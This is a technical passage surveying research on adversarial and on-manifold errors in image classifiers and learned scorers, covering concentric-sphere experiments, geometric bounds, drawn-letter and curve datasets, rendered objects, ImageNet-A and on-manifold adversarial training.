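From the first row to the third, errors become 10,000 times rarer, but the distance only doubles. The main network's distance of 0.18 is below the 0.23 that an error rate of 1 in 10 million would allow, so its errors are somewhat closer than the geometry requires.

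To compare real networks with the limit, the researchers trained 60 of them, using three architectures, five training set sizes and four random starts for each combination. They measured the error rate and the distance to the nearest error at several points during training. The distance was always close to the largest possible for the error rate, both for a network with one hidden layer and for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. On this task, then, changing the architecture can hardly move the errors further away, so a developer has to make them rarer. The comparison covers only networks that still made enough errors to count in a million samples.

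If a scorer errs on 1 in 10 million inputs, the nε bound implies that best-of-1,000 sampling will return a wrongly scored input at most once in 10,000 uses. A gradient search, however, can start from almost any point and find such an input a short distance away.

### How wrong coefficients produce right answers

A simpler model makes it possible to look inside such an error set. Gilmer and colleagues built a "quadratic network", whose hidden units square their inputs. Its output reduces to

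α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where z is the input after a rotation, which leaves its length unchanged. A positive output means "outer sphere". If a point on the inner sphere has all its length along axis i, the output is αᵢ − 1, so αᵢ must not exceed 1. For the outer sphere the output is 1.69αᵢ − 1, so αᵢ must be at least 1/1.69, or 0.59. The network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie in this range.

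After training on one million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. The researchers used the coefficients to estimate an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. These numbers come from the paper's text, but a figure caption gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, which is also far too low for random testing to detect.

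An invented example shows how errors in the coefficients can cancel. Suppose 250 coefficients equal 0.4 and the other 250 equal 1.2, so every one is wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length on each group of axes. The weighted sum is then about 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, which is correctly below 1. On the outer sphere it is about 1.69 × 0.8 = 1.35, which is correctly above 1.

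An error occurs on the inner sphere only if the second group of coordinates holds more than 75% of the squared length. This share varies by only about 3 percentage points between random points, so fewer than one random point in 10¹⁵ exceeds 75%. A search can find an error by changing every coordinate slightly, which shifts squared length from the first group to the second. Turning the vector by 15 degrees is enough, a distance of 0.26 on a sphere of radius 1. Almost every point is therefore within about 0.26 of an error that random testing would almost never find.

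Training can create such errors in a perfect model. When the researchers started the quadratic network with every coefficient in the correct range and continued training, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose quickly. After 1,000 steps, the search could find errors again. The training objective measures average confidence in the correct label, and a network can improve that average while getting worse on points that almost never appear in the data.

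A scorer can also ignore part of its input without a visible loss of accuracy. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, built a classifier for the spheres that computes the length from only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It was nearly 100% accurate on test data, but every point on the outer sphere could be moved along the sphere to an error by shifting more of its length into the ten ignored coordinates. Those coordinates normally hold 2% of the squared length. If the threshold lies midway between the typical computed lengths for the two spheres, an outer point is misclassified once they hold about 23%. Points on the inner sphere are safe from this attack, because leaving out coordinates can only reduce the computed length.

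### When the errors disappear

The result depends on the number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the main training procedure in 10 to 100 dimensions, in steps of 10. Below 100 dimensions, the search eventually found no errors from any of its 100 starting points, though some may still have existed. At 100 dimensions, the mean distance to an error settled at about 0.7, compared with 0.18 at 500 dimensions.

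Whether these errors occur also depends on the data and the model. With an unlimited supply of training points, the quadratic network reached a perfect solution, with all 500 coefficients in the correct range. Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, found the same pattern with logistic regression on the squared coordinates. With 1,000 training points, the error rate on validation data was below 1 in 100,000, but a search on the sphere found points that the model misclassified with more than 99% confidence. With a large training set, the model no longer had such points. Both models had the right form for the task. The network with two ordinary hidden layers, by contrast, still had errors after 50 million training points.

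Bekasov and Murray also tested whether averaging many models helps. They trained 1,000 models on resampled versions of the same data and searched for the point where the average was most wrong. The ensemble still gave the wrong label a probability of 96% there, and so did a second ensemble trained in the same way. The search had exploited the training method, so adding more models of the same kind did not help. A Bayesian average, which samples coefficients according to how well they fit both the data and prior assumptions, gave the wrong label a probability of at most 56%. This flags the point as uncertain, though it does not correct the error. But the Bayesian average was also slightly less confident on ordinary points, at 97.6% on average.

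*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) describes a different method that nearly solves the task with a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, the distance between two random points depends almost entirely on which spheres they are on. Two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere 1.84, and one from each 1.64. If the method links all points less than about 1.49 apart, the inner training points form one cluster and the outer ones stay isolated. The method then classifies a new point as inner if the point links to the cluster. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point fails on this task, because outer points are usually closer to inner points than to one another.

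Garg and colleagues prove that their method works for all but an exponentially small share of points. This is compatible with the isoperimetric bound. If the error rate p falls like e⁻ᶜⁿ, then |Φ⁻¹(p)| grows like √(2cn), and dividing by √n gives a distance of about √(2c), which doesn't depend on the dimension n. The bound forces errors to be close in high dimensions only if the error rate falls more slowly than this.

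In another experiment on concentric spheres, Nagarajan and Kolter rescaled every training point to the other sphere. A trained network misclassified all the rescaled points, although it did well on fresh random ones. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) analyses this failure for infinitely wide networks. Rescaling a point multiplies the output by the ratio of the radii and adds a term that grows with the variance of the output bias, a constant the network learns to add to its output. If this term is too small, the output keeps its sign and the network predicts the original label, which is now wrong. A larger output bias removed the problem. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the failure to the dataset and to the networks' reliance on a point's direction instead of its length, and they doubt that it matters for realistic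 data.

### A theorem for smooth generators

Spheres are a special shape, but a similar argument applies to image generators. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator g turns a latent code z, made of d independent normal numbers, into an image g(z). They also assume that g is smooth, so that nearby codes give nearby images. In the simplest case, the distance between two images is at most L times the distance between their codes. They assume nothing about the classifier. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images that have another generated image with a different predicted label within distance η is at least

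1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²).

At η = 2L this is 83%. After rescaling so that images are on average as long as their codes, a typical image has length √d, where d is the dimension of the code. This length is 10 for d = 100 and 100 for d = 10,000, so if L stays fixed, a distance of 2L becomes small relative to the length of an image as d grows. When distance is measured between latent codes, the theorem holds with L = 1 and needs no smoothness assumption.

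The theorem is about changed predictions, which are not errors if the true label changes too. The bound applies to every way of dividing images into classes, including the correct one. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes do not fool people, then very smooth generators with very many latent dimensions cannot describe natural images.

The inequality behind the theorem applies directly to errors. If a share ε of latent codes produces images that the scorer gets wrong, then the share of codes within distance t of such a code is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + t). With one error in 100,000, as in the bird example, at least half of all codes lie within 4.3 of an error and 99% within 6.6, whereas two random codes are about 14 apart in 100 dimensions and 32 apart in 500. A search over latent codes can therefore start almost anywhere and be relatively close to an error, although the image may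 change a great deal on the way there.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the theorem with networks trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on CIFAR-10, using generators with 100-dimensional codes. The table gives the distance within which the predicted label changes for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the typical length of a code or image.

| Search | Limit from the theorem | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained network |
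|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, latent codes | 0.016 | 0.0061–0.0066 | – |
| SVHN, generated images | 0.36 | 0.031–0.033 | – |
| CIFAR-10, latent codes | 0.016 | 0.0025–0.0030 | 0.0036 |
| CIFAR-10, generated images | 0.10 | 0.0048–0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| CIFAR-10, any pixels | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 |

For latent codes, the limit is two to seven times the measured distances. For images, it is at least ten times those distances, so the theorem explains only a small part of how easily these labels change. In the last two rows, adversarial training (training a network on attacked images) made it ten times harder to change a label with arbitrary pixel changes, but only about 1.4 times harder when the changed image had to come from the generator.

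The paper also proves two theorems about possible defences. If two classifiers agree on almost all images, then under the same assumptions, for most images, some small change alters both predictions, so adding a second scorer does not necessarily protect against such changes. A classifier that first projects its input onto the generator's outputs is at least half as robust to arbitrary pixel changes as it is to changes that stay on the manifold, but the projection does not correct its errors on the generator's own images.

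### From spheres to photographs

The concentric spheres experiment shows that a scorer with no errors in a huge random test can still have errors that a search confined to the manifold will find. It does not show how close an image classifier's errors are, because photographs, unlike points on the spheres, are not spread evenly in every direction.

Gilmer and colleagues showed that for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate alone does not determine the average distance to an error. They made a hypothetical error set by cutting off 1% of the digits with a flat cut across the direction in which digits vary most. The mean distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. An ordinary network had a slightly lower error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average, much closer than its error rate required. A cut across a direction in which digits hardly vary gave a set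 100 times smaller than the first, at a distance of 0.084. All these distances are for arbitrary pixel changes, so a search restricted to real digits may have to go further.

Measurements on photographs agree with this. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method for estimating how much the shape of a dataset limits robustness, and found that the best models fell well short of this limit in most settings. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) refined the estimate in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They estimated that an imperfect classifier could in principle withstand all pixel changes of up to 8/255 on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that this kind of geometry is not the main cause of adversarial examples in such datasets. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found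 a lower limit when the hypothetical errors have to fall on images whose labels are uncertain, so these estimates depend on which error sets count as plausible.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same images at many resolutions. As the number of pixels grew, the part of the space occupied by each class shrank exponentially, which violates the assumptions of most geometric explanations. Yet adversarial examples became easier to make, and forcing a particular wrong label took little extra effort. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the networks themselves.

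Work on random, untrained networks supports the second possibility. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that convolutional networks, the standard type for images, have adversarial examples before any training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, then proved under mild assumptions that a single gradient step usually finds one, at a distance of about the input's length divided by √d, where d here is the number of input values. Neither these proofs nor the resolution experiments keep the altered image on the manifold, so they provide little evidence about natural-looking errors.

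For natural images, the number of dimensions along the manifold matters more than the number of pixels. Salvatore and colleagues measured about 20 dimensions for the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class, well below the 100 at which errors first appeared on the spheres. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, a classifier with 99% accuracy could keep its errors about 0.5 away from a typical point, half the radius, compared with 0.10 in 500 dimensions. But image classifiers make far more errors than the sphere networks did, and those errors need not be as far from typical points as the manifold allows.

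## Search on the manifold of drawn images with a known generator

When a program draws images from known parameters, changing the parameters moves an image along the manifold, and the program can supply each image's true label. People can also look at the images and judge whether a mistake is blatant or understandable. Points on the concentric spheres have exact labels too, but each point is a list of 500 numbers, so nobody can judge a mistake by looking at it. People can judge mistakes on photographs, but nobody knows exactly where the manifold of photographs lies.

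Researchers have few datasets of this kind. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) write that researchers must choose between mathematical surfaces of limited relevance and real datasets whose geometry can only be estimated coarsely. They extend two small image collections to provide an alternative. The main evidence about errors on the manifold comes from one dataset of letters and one of curves.

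### Letters in a thousand fonts

Stutz and colleagues drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each letter, with rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction, to make 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. The dataset is called FONTS, and the classifier's task is to name the letter. Six numbers describe the transformation: two for the shift, two for the shear, one for the scale and one for the rotation. These numbers, the font and the letter completely determine the image. The drawing program is differentiable, so a search can compute how the classifier's loss responds to each of the six numbers.

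Let z be the parameters of an image with label y, g the drawing program, f the classifier and L its loss. The search looks for a change ζ to the parameters that solves

max L(f(g(z + ζ)), y), with no entry of ζ larger than η = 0.3.

The search follows the gradient for up to 40 steps, starts five times from different random changes, and stops as soon as the predicted label changes. The font and the letter stay fixed, so the result is always the same letter in a different pose. The limit allows a rotation of 17 degrees either way and most of the range of shifts and scales, if it is in the same units as the parameters' ranges.

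For comparison, the researchers also ran an ordinary attack that could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. To measure how far each resulting image was from the manifold, they searched for the closest pose of the same letter. The closest pose was almost always the original one. Moving along the manifold therefore brought the image no closer to the attacked version, so the attack had left the manifold almost at right angles.

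Stutz and colleagues explain this by arguing that a well-trained classifier has a low and nearly constant loss on natural images. If a function is constant along a surface, its gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold by the most direct route.

The poses of one letter form a six-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixel values, so a random direction in that space has, on average, less than 1% of its squared length along the surface. Any pattern unrelated to the letter's pose would therefore also leave the manifold at almost a right angle. The right angle shows that the pixel attack makes no use of the pose, but it is weak evidence about how many poses the classifier gets wrong.

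The search over poses found misclassified letters that look like any other rotated or sheared letter in the dataset. Stutz and colleagues report that these were significantly harder to find than regular adversarial examples.

### On-manifold errors and generalization

The number of errors the search found depended on how much data the classifier was trained on. Stutz and colleagues trained five networks on each amount of data, from 250 to 40,000 images. For each amount, they compared the networks' average test error with the search's average success rate. The test error is the share of random test images that a network gets wrong. The success rate is the share of correctly classified test images from which the search reaches an error.

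Test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell as the training set grew, and the success rate followed the test error closely. The same relationship held for other network architectures and other attacks, though it was mostly linear for one attack and curved for another. But unless a network had been adversarially trained, its test error had almost no effect on how often pixel attacks succeeded. For simple fully connected networks, pixel attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time at every level of test error.

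Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness "is essentially generalization", meaning good performance on new inputs from the same distribution. An on-manifold adversarial example could have appeared as a test image, so it is an ordinary test error found by a search. More training data shrinks the set of images the model gets wrong, so fewer images are close to that set.

This is true of each error, but the test error measures the size of the error set, while the success rate measures how many images lie near it. On the 500-dimensional spheres, errors were too rare for random tests to find but close to almost every point. The FONTS search moves in only six dimensions, where few points lie near a small error set. Suppose six parameters follow a normal distribution and one setting in 10 million is an error. The geometry then guarantees only that half of all settings have an error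 within a distance of 5.2, which is more than the typical distance of 3.5 between two random settings. The close link between the two rates in FONTS may therefore not carry over to generators with hundreds of latent dimensions.

For the simplest kind of scorer, the relationship can be worked out exactly. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study a task in which the true label depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, and the model has learned slightly different weights. They call an attack consistent if it leaves the true weighted sum unchanged. Let θ be the angle between the true weights and the learned ones. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers and the label is the sign of the sum, the test error is θ/π. Their formula for the share of inputs that a consistent attack of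 length η can flip then reduces to

2Φ(η sin θ) − 1.

A test error of 1% corresponds to an angle of 1.8 degrees. At that angle, attacks of length 1 can flip 2.5% of inputs, and attacks of length 10 can flip 25%. This share goes to zero as the test error does if the attack length is fixed, which agrees with the results on FONTS, but it approaches 100% as the permitted length grows if the test error is fixed.

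But to flip an input that lies one standard deviation from the true boundary, the attack has to push it 32 standard deviations sideways, where no natural input lies. A realistic attack has to keep the sideways coordinate within four standard deviations, where 99.99% of inputs lie. The linear model's errors are then all within 0.13 standard deviations of the true boundary. Neural networks are more flexible, so they could also be wrong about inputs farther from the boundary.

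### Curves that cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats tested this with the Squiggles dataset, in which the classifier must decide whether a curve crosses itself. In the version they analyse most closely, each curve is the sum of 300 sine waves. Each wave has two amplitudes, a frequency and a phase, so the latent code has 1,200 numbers. The program computes 100 points along the curve, connects them with straight lines to check for a crossing, and draws the result at 60 by 60 pixels.

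A curve can gradually gain or lose a crossing, so both labels share one latent space, unlike in FONTS, where the letter is fixed. Kindermans and Staats object that earlier experiments assumed a separate manifold for each class and so left out the true boundary between classes. The objection partly applies even to FONTS, since an H turned by 90 degrees can look like an I with serifs. With a shared latent space, researchers can measure how close each error is to the boundary.

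The classifier was a ResNet-34, a common type of image network, trained on 66 million curves that it saw once each. Its accuracy rose with the amount of training data, from 89.35% with about 33,000 curves to 97.95% with about two million and 98.75% with the full set. The researchers then attacked the classifier in pixel space and in latent space. They tried nine limits for the latent attack, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and found 0.075 the most effective.

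| Search | Accuracy, 60 × 60 pixels | Accuracy, 120 × 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Latent code, most effective limit | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Pixels, limit 0.15 | 12.86% | – |
| Pixels, limit 0.15, network trained with noise | 92.84% | 96.50% |

The pixel attack lowered the network's accuracy by 86 percentage points with changes that are very hard to see, while the latent attack lowered it by four. Keeping the search on the manifold therefore removed about 95% of the accuracy loss, but the latent attack still quadrupled the error rate, from 1.25% to 5.2%. At the higher resolution, the network was more accurate and the latent attack reduced its accuracy even less, although the error rate still more than tripled.

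The networks in the last row of the table trained on images with random pixel noise. Kindermans and Staats describe this as inflating the manifold, because slightly altered images now belong to the training distribution. Training on noisy images eliminated 92% of the successful pixel attacks at the lower resolution, which supports the manifold assumption. The researchers do not expect the method to scale indefinitely. The volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so handling larger attacks can require even more training data.

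To measure how borderline an error was, the researchers moved each curve through latent space until its computed label changed. The smallest movement limit at which the label changed is an upper bound on the curve's distance to the true boundary. They guided the search with a network trained on a different family of curves, so that it would be less likely to make the same errors as the network they were examining.

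Only 6% of ordinary curves lay within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 53% of the curves that the network misclassified without an attack. Errors from the latent attack were typically closer to the boundary than ordinary curves but farther from it than errors made without an attack. Errors from the pixel attack were no closer to the boundary than ordinary curves, so that attack worked on both easy and hard curves.

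In the sample images, the latent errors look ambiguous to a person too. Often the network has missed a crossing that is hard to spot. Kindermans and Staats call most of the remaining errors excusable, based on examples and the measured distances rather than a test with human viewers. They acknowledge that a few errors lie relatively far from the boundary and could count as truly adversarial.

Squiggles is the most favorable setting for a realism constraint because the manifold is exact, a program supplies the labels, and the training set is about 55 times the size of ImageNet. In both FONTS and Squiggles, on-manifold errors exist but are harder to find than regular adversarial examples, and a better classifier has fewer of them. In Squiggles, the errors left in a very good classifier are mostly borderline, but a developer with a weaker scorer cannot assume that its errors are borderline too.

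### Objects under a moving camera

The result can be much worse when the classifier is mediocre, as a third dataset shows. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, trained networks on half a million computer-rendered images of objects and then searched for nearby camera positions and lighting that caused mistakes. The object stays the same, so its true label does too. They searched with an evolution strategy, a gradient-free method that tries random changes to the parameters, keeps those that most reduce the network's performance, and concentrates the next round around them.

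*Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, gives results for seven networks. The last two columns show how often the search found an error near a correctly classified image.

| Network | Accuracy | Errors found by moving the camera | Errors found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
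| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For ResNet18, the average change in camera position was only 1.83% of its range. The success rate of the camera search falls almost steadily as accuracy rises, which fits the link to generalization that Stutz and colleagues found with letters. But no network here is close to the 98.75% accuracy of the Squiggles classifier. When a network misclassifies a quarter of ordinary images, it is not surprising that a search finds an error near most of the others. The errors were also spread across camera positions and angles with no clear pattern, and they included views that people find easy.

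In the same study, Madan and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points from two separate high-dimensional cubes, a task that a simple decision tree can solve. The networks were more than 99% accurate, yet the search found an error near almost every correctly classified point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the amount of data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough. Retraining a robust 20-dimensional network from new random starting weights raised the search's success rate to 99%, whereas retraining it with new data left the rate at 8%.

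This finding agrees with the result for the spheres and limits what we can conclude from a low test error. It also supports Kindermans and Staats in one respect, because the errors in the cubes lay near the edge of each class. Madan and colleagues could not check whether the same was true of the rendered objects, because the true boundary between two kinds of object is hard to define.

### Training on the errors

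If a search can find on-manifold errors, a developer can train on them. Stutz and colleagues call this on-manifold adversarial training. With w for the network's weights and n counting the training images, the objective is

min over w of Σₙ max over ζ of L(f(g(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ), with no entry of ζ larger than η.

For each letter, the inner search looks for a nearby pose on which the current network has a high loss. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. As the network improves, the search has to find new poses with high loss. Half of the training images remain unaltered.

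On FONTS, adversarial training on difficult poses lowered the test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. Adversarial training on pixel changes lowered accuracy, and the network needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the extra task of learning to ignore noise patterns that never occur in natural images. Training on difficult poses doesn't add this task, because those images do occur.

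Most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced the exact drawing program with a separately trained generator for each letter. The benefit was smaller on datasets that were harder for a generator to imitate. When they used one generator for all the letters, the training became slightly harmful. The search could turn one letter into another without changing the training label, so the network learned from wrong labels.

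Stutz and colleagues also tried random changes to the latent code and found them ineffective, so in their experiments the gain came from the search. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) reports that random noise does improve generalization and robustness if it follows the manifold, and improves them more than noise that ignores the manifold. The two results are compatible if the benefit of random on-manifold noise depends on the task, or if it is much smaller than the benefit of a search.

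Collecting errors once and adding them to the training set may achieve much less. In the 100-dimensional version of the cubes, Madan and colleagues added 20,000 errors to 100,000 ordinary points and trained the network again. The search still found an error from every starting point. They explain that the errors come from the training distribution, so adding them only modestly increases the amount of data. Stutz and colleagues use a different procedure, repeating the search throughout training, and they have only six dimensions to cover.

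A single collection did help in a more realistic case. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images. They searched the outputs of the image generator Stable Diffusion by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the random noise it starts from. Every image found this way is AI-generated, so a verdict of "real" is always wrong.

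The detectors recognized the generator's ordinary images as AI-generated for all 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, the search then found six images that a detector classified as real, often after only about ten steps. Training on the resulting 6,000 images made the detectors significantly better at recognizing images from other generators. The detectors had apparently relied on patterns specific to their training images, and the search exposed this. Here, too, fixing errors on the manifold improved generalization, though a person may be unable to verify the label "AI-generated" by looking at an image.

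### How far an optimizer can go

The experiments with letters and curves search for errors near a given image. An optimizer that maximizes a score does not have to stay near any particular image. It can try many starting points, move as far as the generator allows and keep the highest-scoring result, so the success rate of a local search does not measure the risk that such an optimizer poses.

In FONTS, the local search cannot change the font. A classifier might correctly classify a plain "G" in every permitted pose and still mistake some ornamental "C" for a "G". A search for the image that the classifier scores highest as a "G" could cover all 1,000 fonts and every pose, and it would need only one such "C" to return the wrong letter.

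In Squiggles, the most effective limit on search distance was 0.075. Two random curves are about 42 apart in amplitudes and frequencies alone, so this search covers less than 1/500 of the distance between typical curves. However, an optimizer can repeat the search from many curves. If 5.2% of starting curves lead to an error, 100 random starts have a 99.5% chance of including at least one that does. Whether the optimizer then returns the error depends on the error's score. A borderline curve probably scores lower than a curve with an obvious crossing, so the optimizer would probably discard it, but it would keep a curve that wrongly gets a high score.

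Kindermans and Staats also tried larger limits, up to 4.8, and the attack became less effective. It changed more of the true labels, and the curves it produced were often easier to classify. So when the search pushed further towards the other label, it mostly produced curves that really had gained or lost a crossing, which is what a developer hopes an optimizer will do.

It does not mean that there were no errors within reach. The geometric inequality for latent codes that applies to smooth generators also applies here, with one adjustment. The phases are uniform between 0 and 2π, and turning a normal number into such a phase stretches distances by a factor of up to √(2π), or about 2.5. With an error rate of 1.25%, the share of curves that have a misclassified curve within a distance of 4.8 is at least

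Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.0125) + 4.8/√(2π)) ≈ 37%.

The attack with this limit left the network wrong on at most 5.2% of curves, so it missed most of the errors within reach. This is partly because the attack is designed to change the network's prediction, which can happen either through an error or because the curve really gains a crossing. An optimizer that only maximizes the score can also succeed either way, which is reassuring as long as real crossings score at least as high as false ones.

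Finding out how high on-manifold errors can score would require searching the whole latent space for the highest-scoring curves and then checking their computed labels. Neither FONTS nor Squiggles includes such a test, although both have everything it needs. The closest result comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose search found errors for every prompt. It was limited to 100 steps but had no fixed limit on distance. Because it stopped as soon as the detector's decision changed, it doesn't show how high those scores can go either.

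## Natural-looking errors in real photographs and learned image models

An unaltered photograph lies on the data manifold by definition. If a classifier mislabels one that a person can clearly recognize, the mistake cannot come from a flaw in a drawing program or a generator. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduces ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 such photographs.

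### Photographs that fool classifiers

The researchers chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between them would be blatant. A Norwich terrier looks much like a Norfolk terrier, but a Persian cat looks nothing like a candle. They downloaded photographs of these classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users tag what they upload, and filtered them in three steps:

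1. Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled ten crops of each photograph. The researchers deleted the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
2. They kept at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, because a few confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, were very common.
3. They inspected the rest and kept clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

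For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. The first step left 8,925, about 11%, and the second left 1,452. They picked 80 of these and could have picked hundreds more. Errors on natural photographs were thus far more common than the one in 100,000 in the earlier bird example, although some of the 8,925 photographs may have been unclear or mislabeled.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
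|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on about ten times as much data | 11.4% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |
| Graduate students (estimate) | about 90% |

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs of these classes right. The ResNet-50 result is low by design, because the filter used the same type of network. But the photographs also fooled networks that weren't used in the selection, including DeiT, which has a very different structure. Adversarial training, which protects against small pixel changes, made ResNet-50 slightly worse.

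Scores on ImageNet-A have since risen to the human level. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% for a model trained mainly on 5.4 billion captioned images, and 90.5% for a competing model, SigLIP 2. Neither model was trained specifically on ImageNet's labels, and both choose the class whose name best matches the image. The billions of web images used for training may include some ImageNet-A photographs, but scores have also risen on other difficult tests. One is ObjectNet, a set of crowd-sourced photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints (*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, 2021). The larger model in *Perception Encoder* scored 88.2% on the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet.

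Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs in ImageNet-A to expose the weaknesses of ResNet-50, so a newer model's high score on them does not measure how many natural errors that model makes. Repeating their filter with the newer model would produce a different set. An optimizer similarly searches for errors using the current scorer. Even on the old set, the best newer model mislabels about 550 photographs, though people probably mislabel some of them too.

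The ImageNet-A photographs are real but unusual as a group. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the averages and correlations of features that the Inception network computes for two collections of images, and is zero when these match. The FID is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test photographs, and about 50 between the validation photographs and ImageNet-A. A realism constraint could therefore rule out a collection like ImageNet-A if it requires an optimizer's outputs as a group to resemble typical photographs, but it would admit every image in the collection if it requires only that each one could be a photograph.

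Hendrycks and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They kept photographs that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, such as pictures of a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles the class "triceratops". This filter is closer to what an optimizer does, because it selects for high scores.

The researchers mixed these photographs with ordinary ones and tested whether low confidence could identify them. On their measure, perfect separation gives 100% and a random order gives 16.7%. ResNet-50 reached 16.2%, again partly because of how the photographs were selected, but DeiT-base reached only 24.8%. The confidence scores therefore gave little indication of which photographs showed something else entirely.

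### Backgrounds that stand in for objects

After viewing tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues attributed many of the errors to shortcuts, which are features that usually accompany a class in the training data but do not define it. Because training links the label to the whole image, a classifier can learn to associate wood with nails, snow with shovels and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Their examples also include associating feeders with hummingbirds, which other researchers tested three years later by collecting images of feeders without birds.

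An invented example shows why training rewards a shortcut. Suppose one training photograph in 1,000 shows a hummingbird. A feeder appears in 20% of those photographs and in one in 100,000 of the others. The probability that a training photograph with a feeder also shows a hummingbird is then

(0.001 × 0.2) / (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 95%.

A classifier that labels a photograph "hummingbird" whenever it detects a feeder lowers its training loss and does well on test photographs from the same source. But the rule's accuracy depends on how often the feeders in a collection have hummingbirds on them. The rule is nearly always wrong for feeders in a garden shop's catalogue, where the pictures are also natural photographs but almost no feeder has a bird on it.

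The evidence for this account comes mostly from looking at errors and at heatmaps of the image regions that influence the output. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) presents such heatmaps for three ImageNet-A photographs. In one, a ResNet-50 labelled a school bus between snowbanks as a snowplow, and the heatmap highlighted the bus and the snow. Changing the input gives stronger evidence. For example, a network confidently mislabelled an image as "banana", but labelled it correctly after Hendrycks and colleagues changed only its colours.

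Shortcuts explain some errors less well than others. In different frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel", which have no obvious background in common. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. If a few shared shortcuts caused most of the errors, training on those 6,000 examples would probably have helped at least a little.

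### Searching through a learned generator

Searching existing photographs can reveal only the errors that a scorer makes on those photographs. A learned generator makes new images on demand, and with most generators the search can also follow the scorer's gradient. However, the researcher then has to establish what each generated image shows and whether it is natural, both of which people could check for ImageNet-A by looking at the real photographs.

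Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They also trained an inverter, which finds a latent code for a given image. They then sampled random codes near the image's code, widened the range until the classifier's prediction changed, and kept the closest code that changed it. The search needs no gradients, so they could also apply it to random forests, sentence classifiers and Google Translate.

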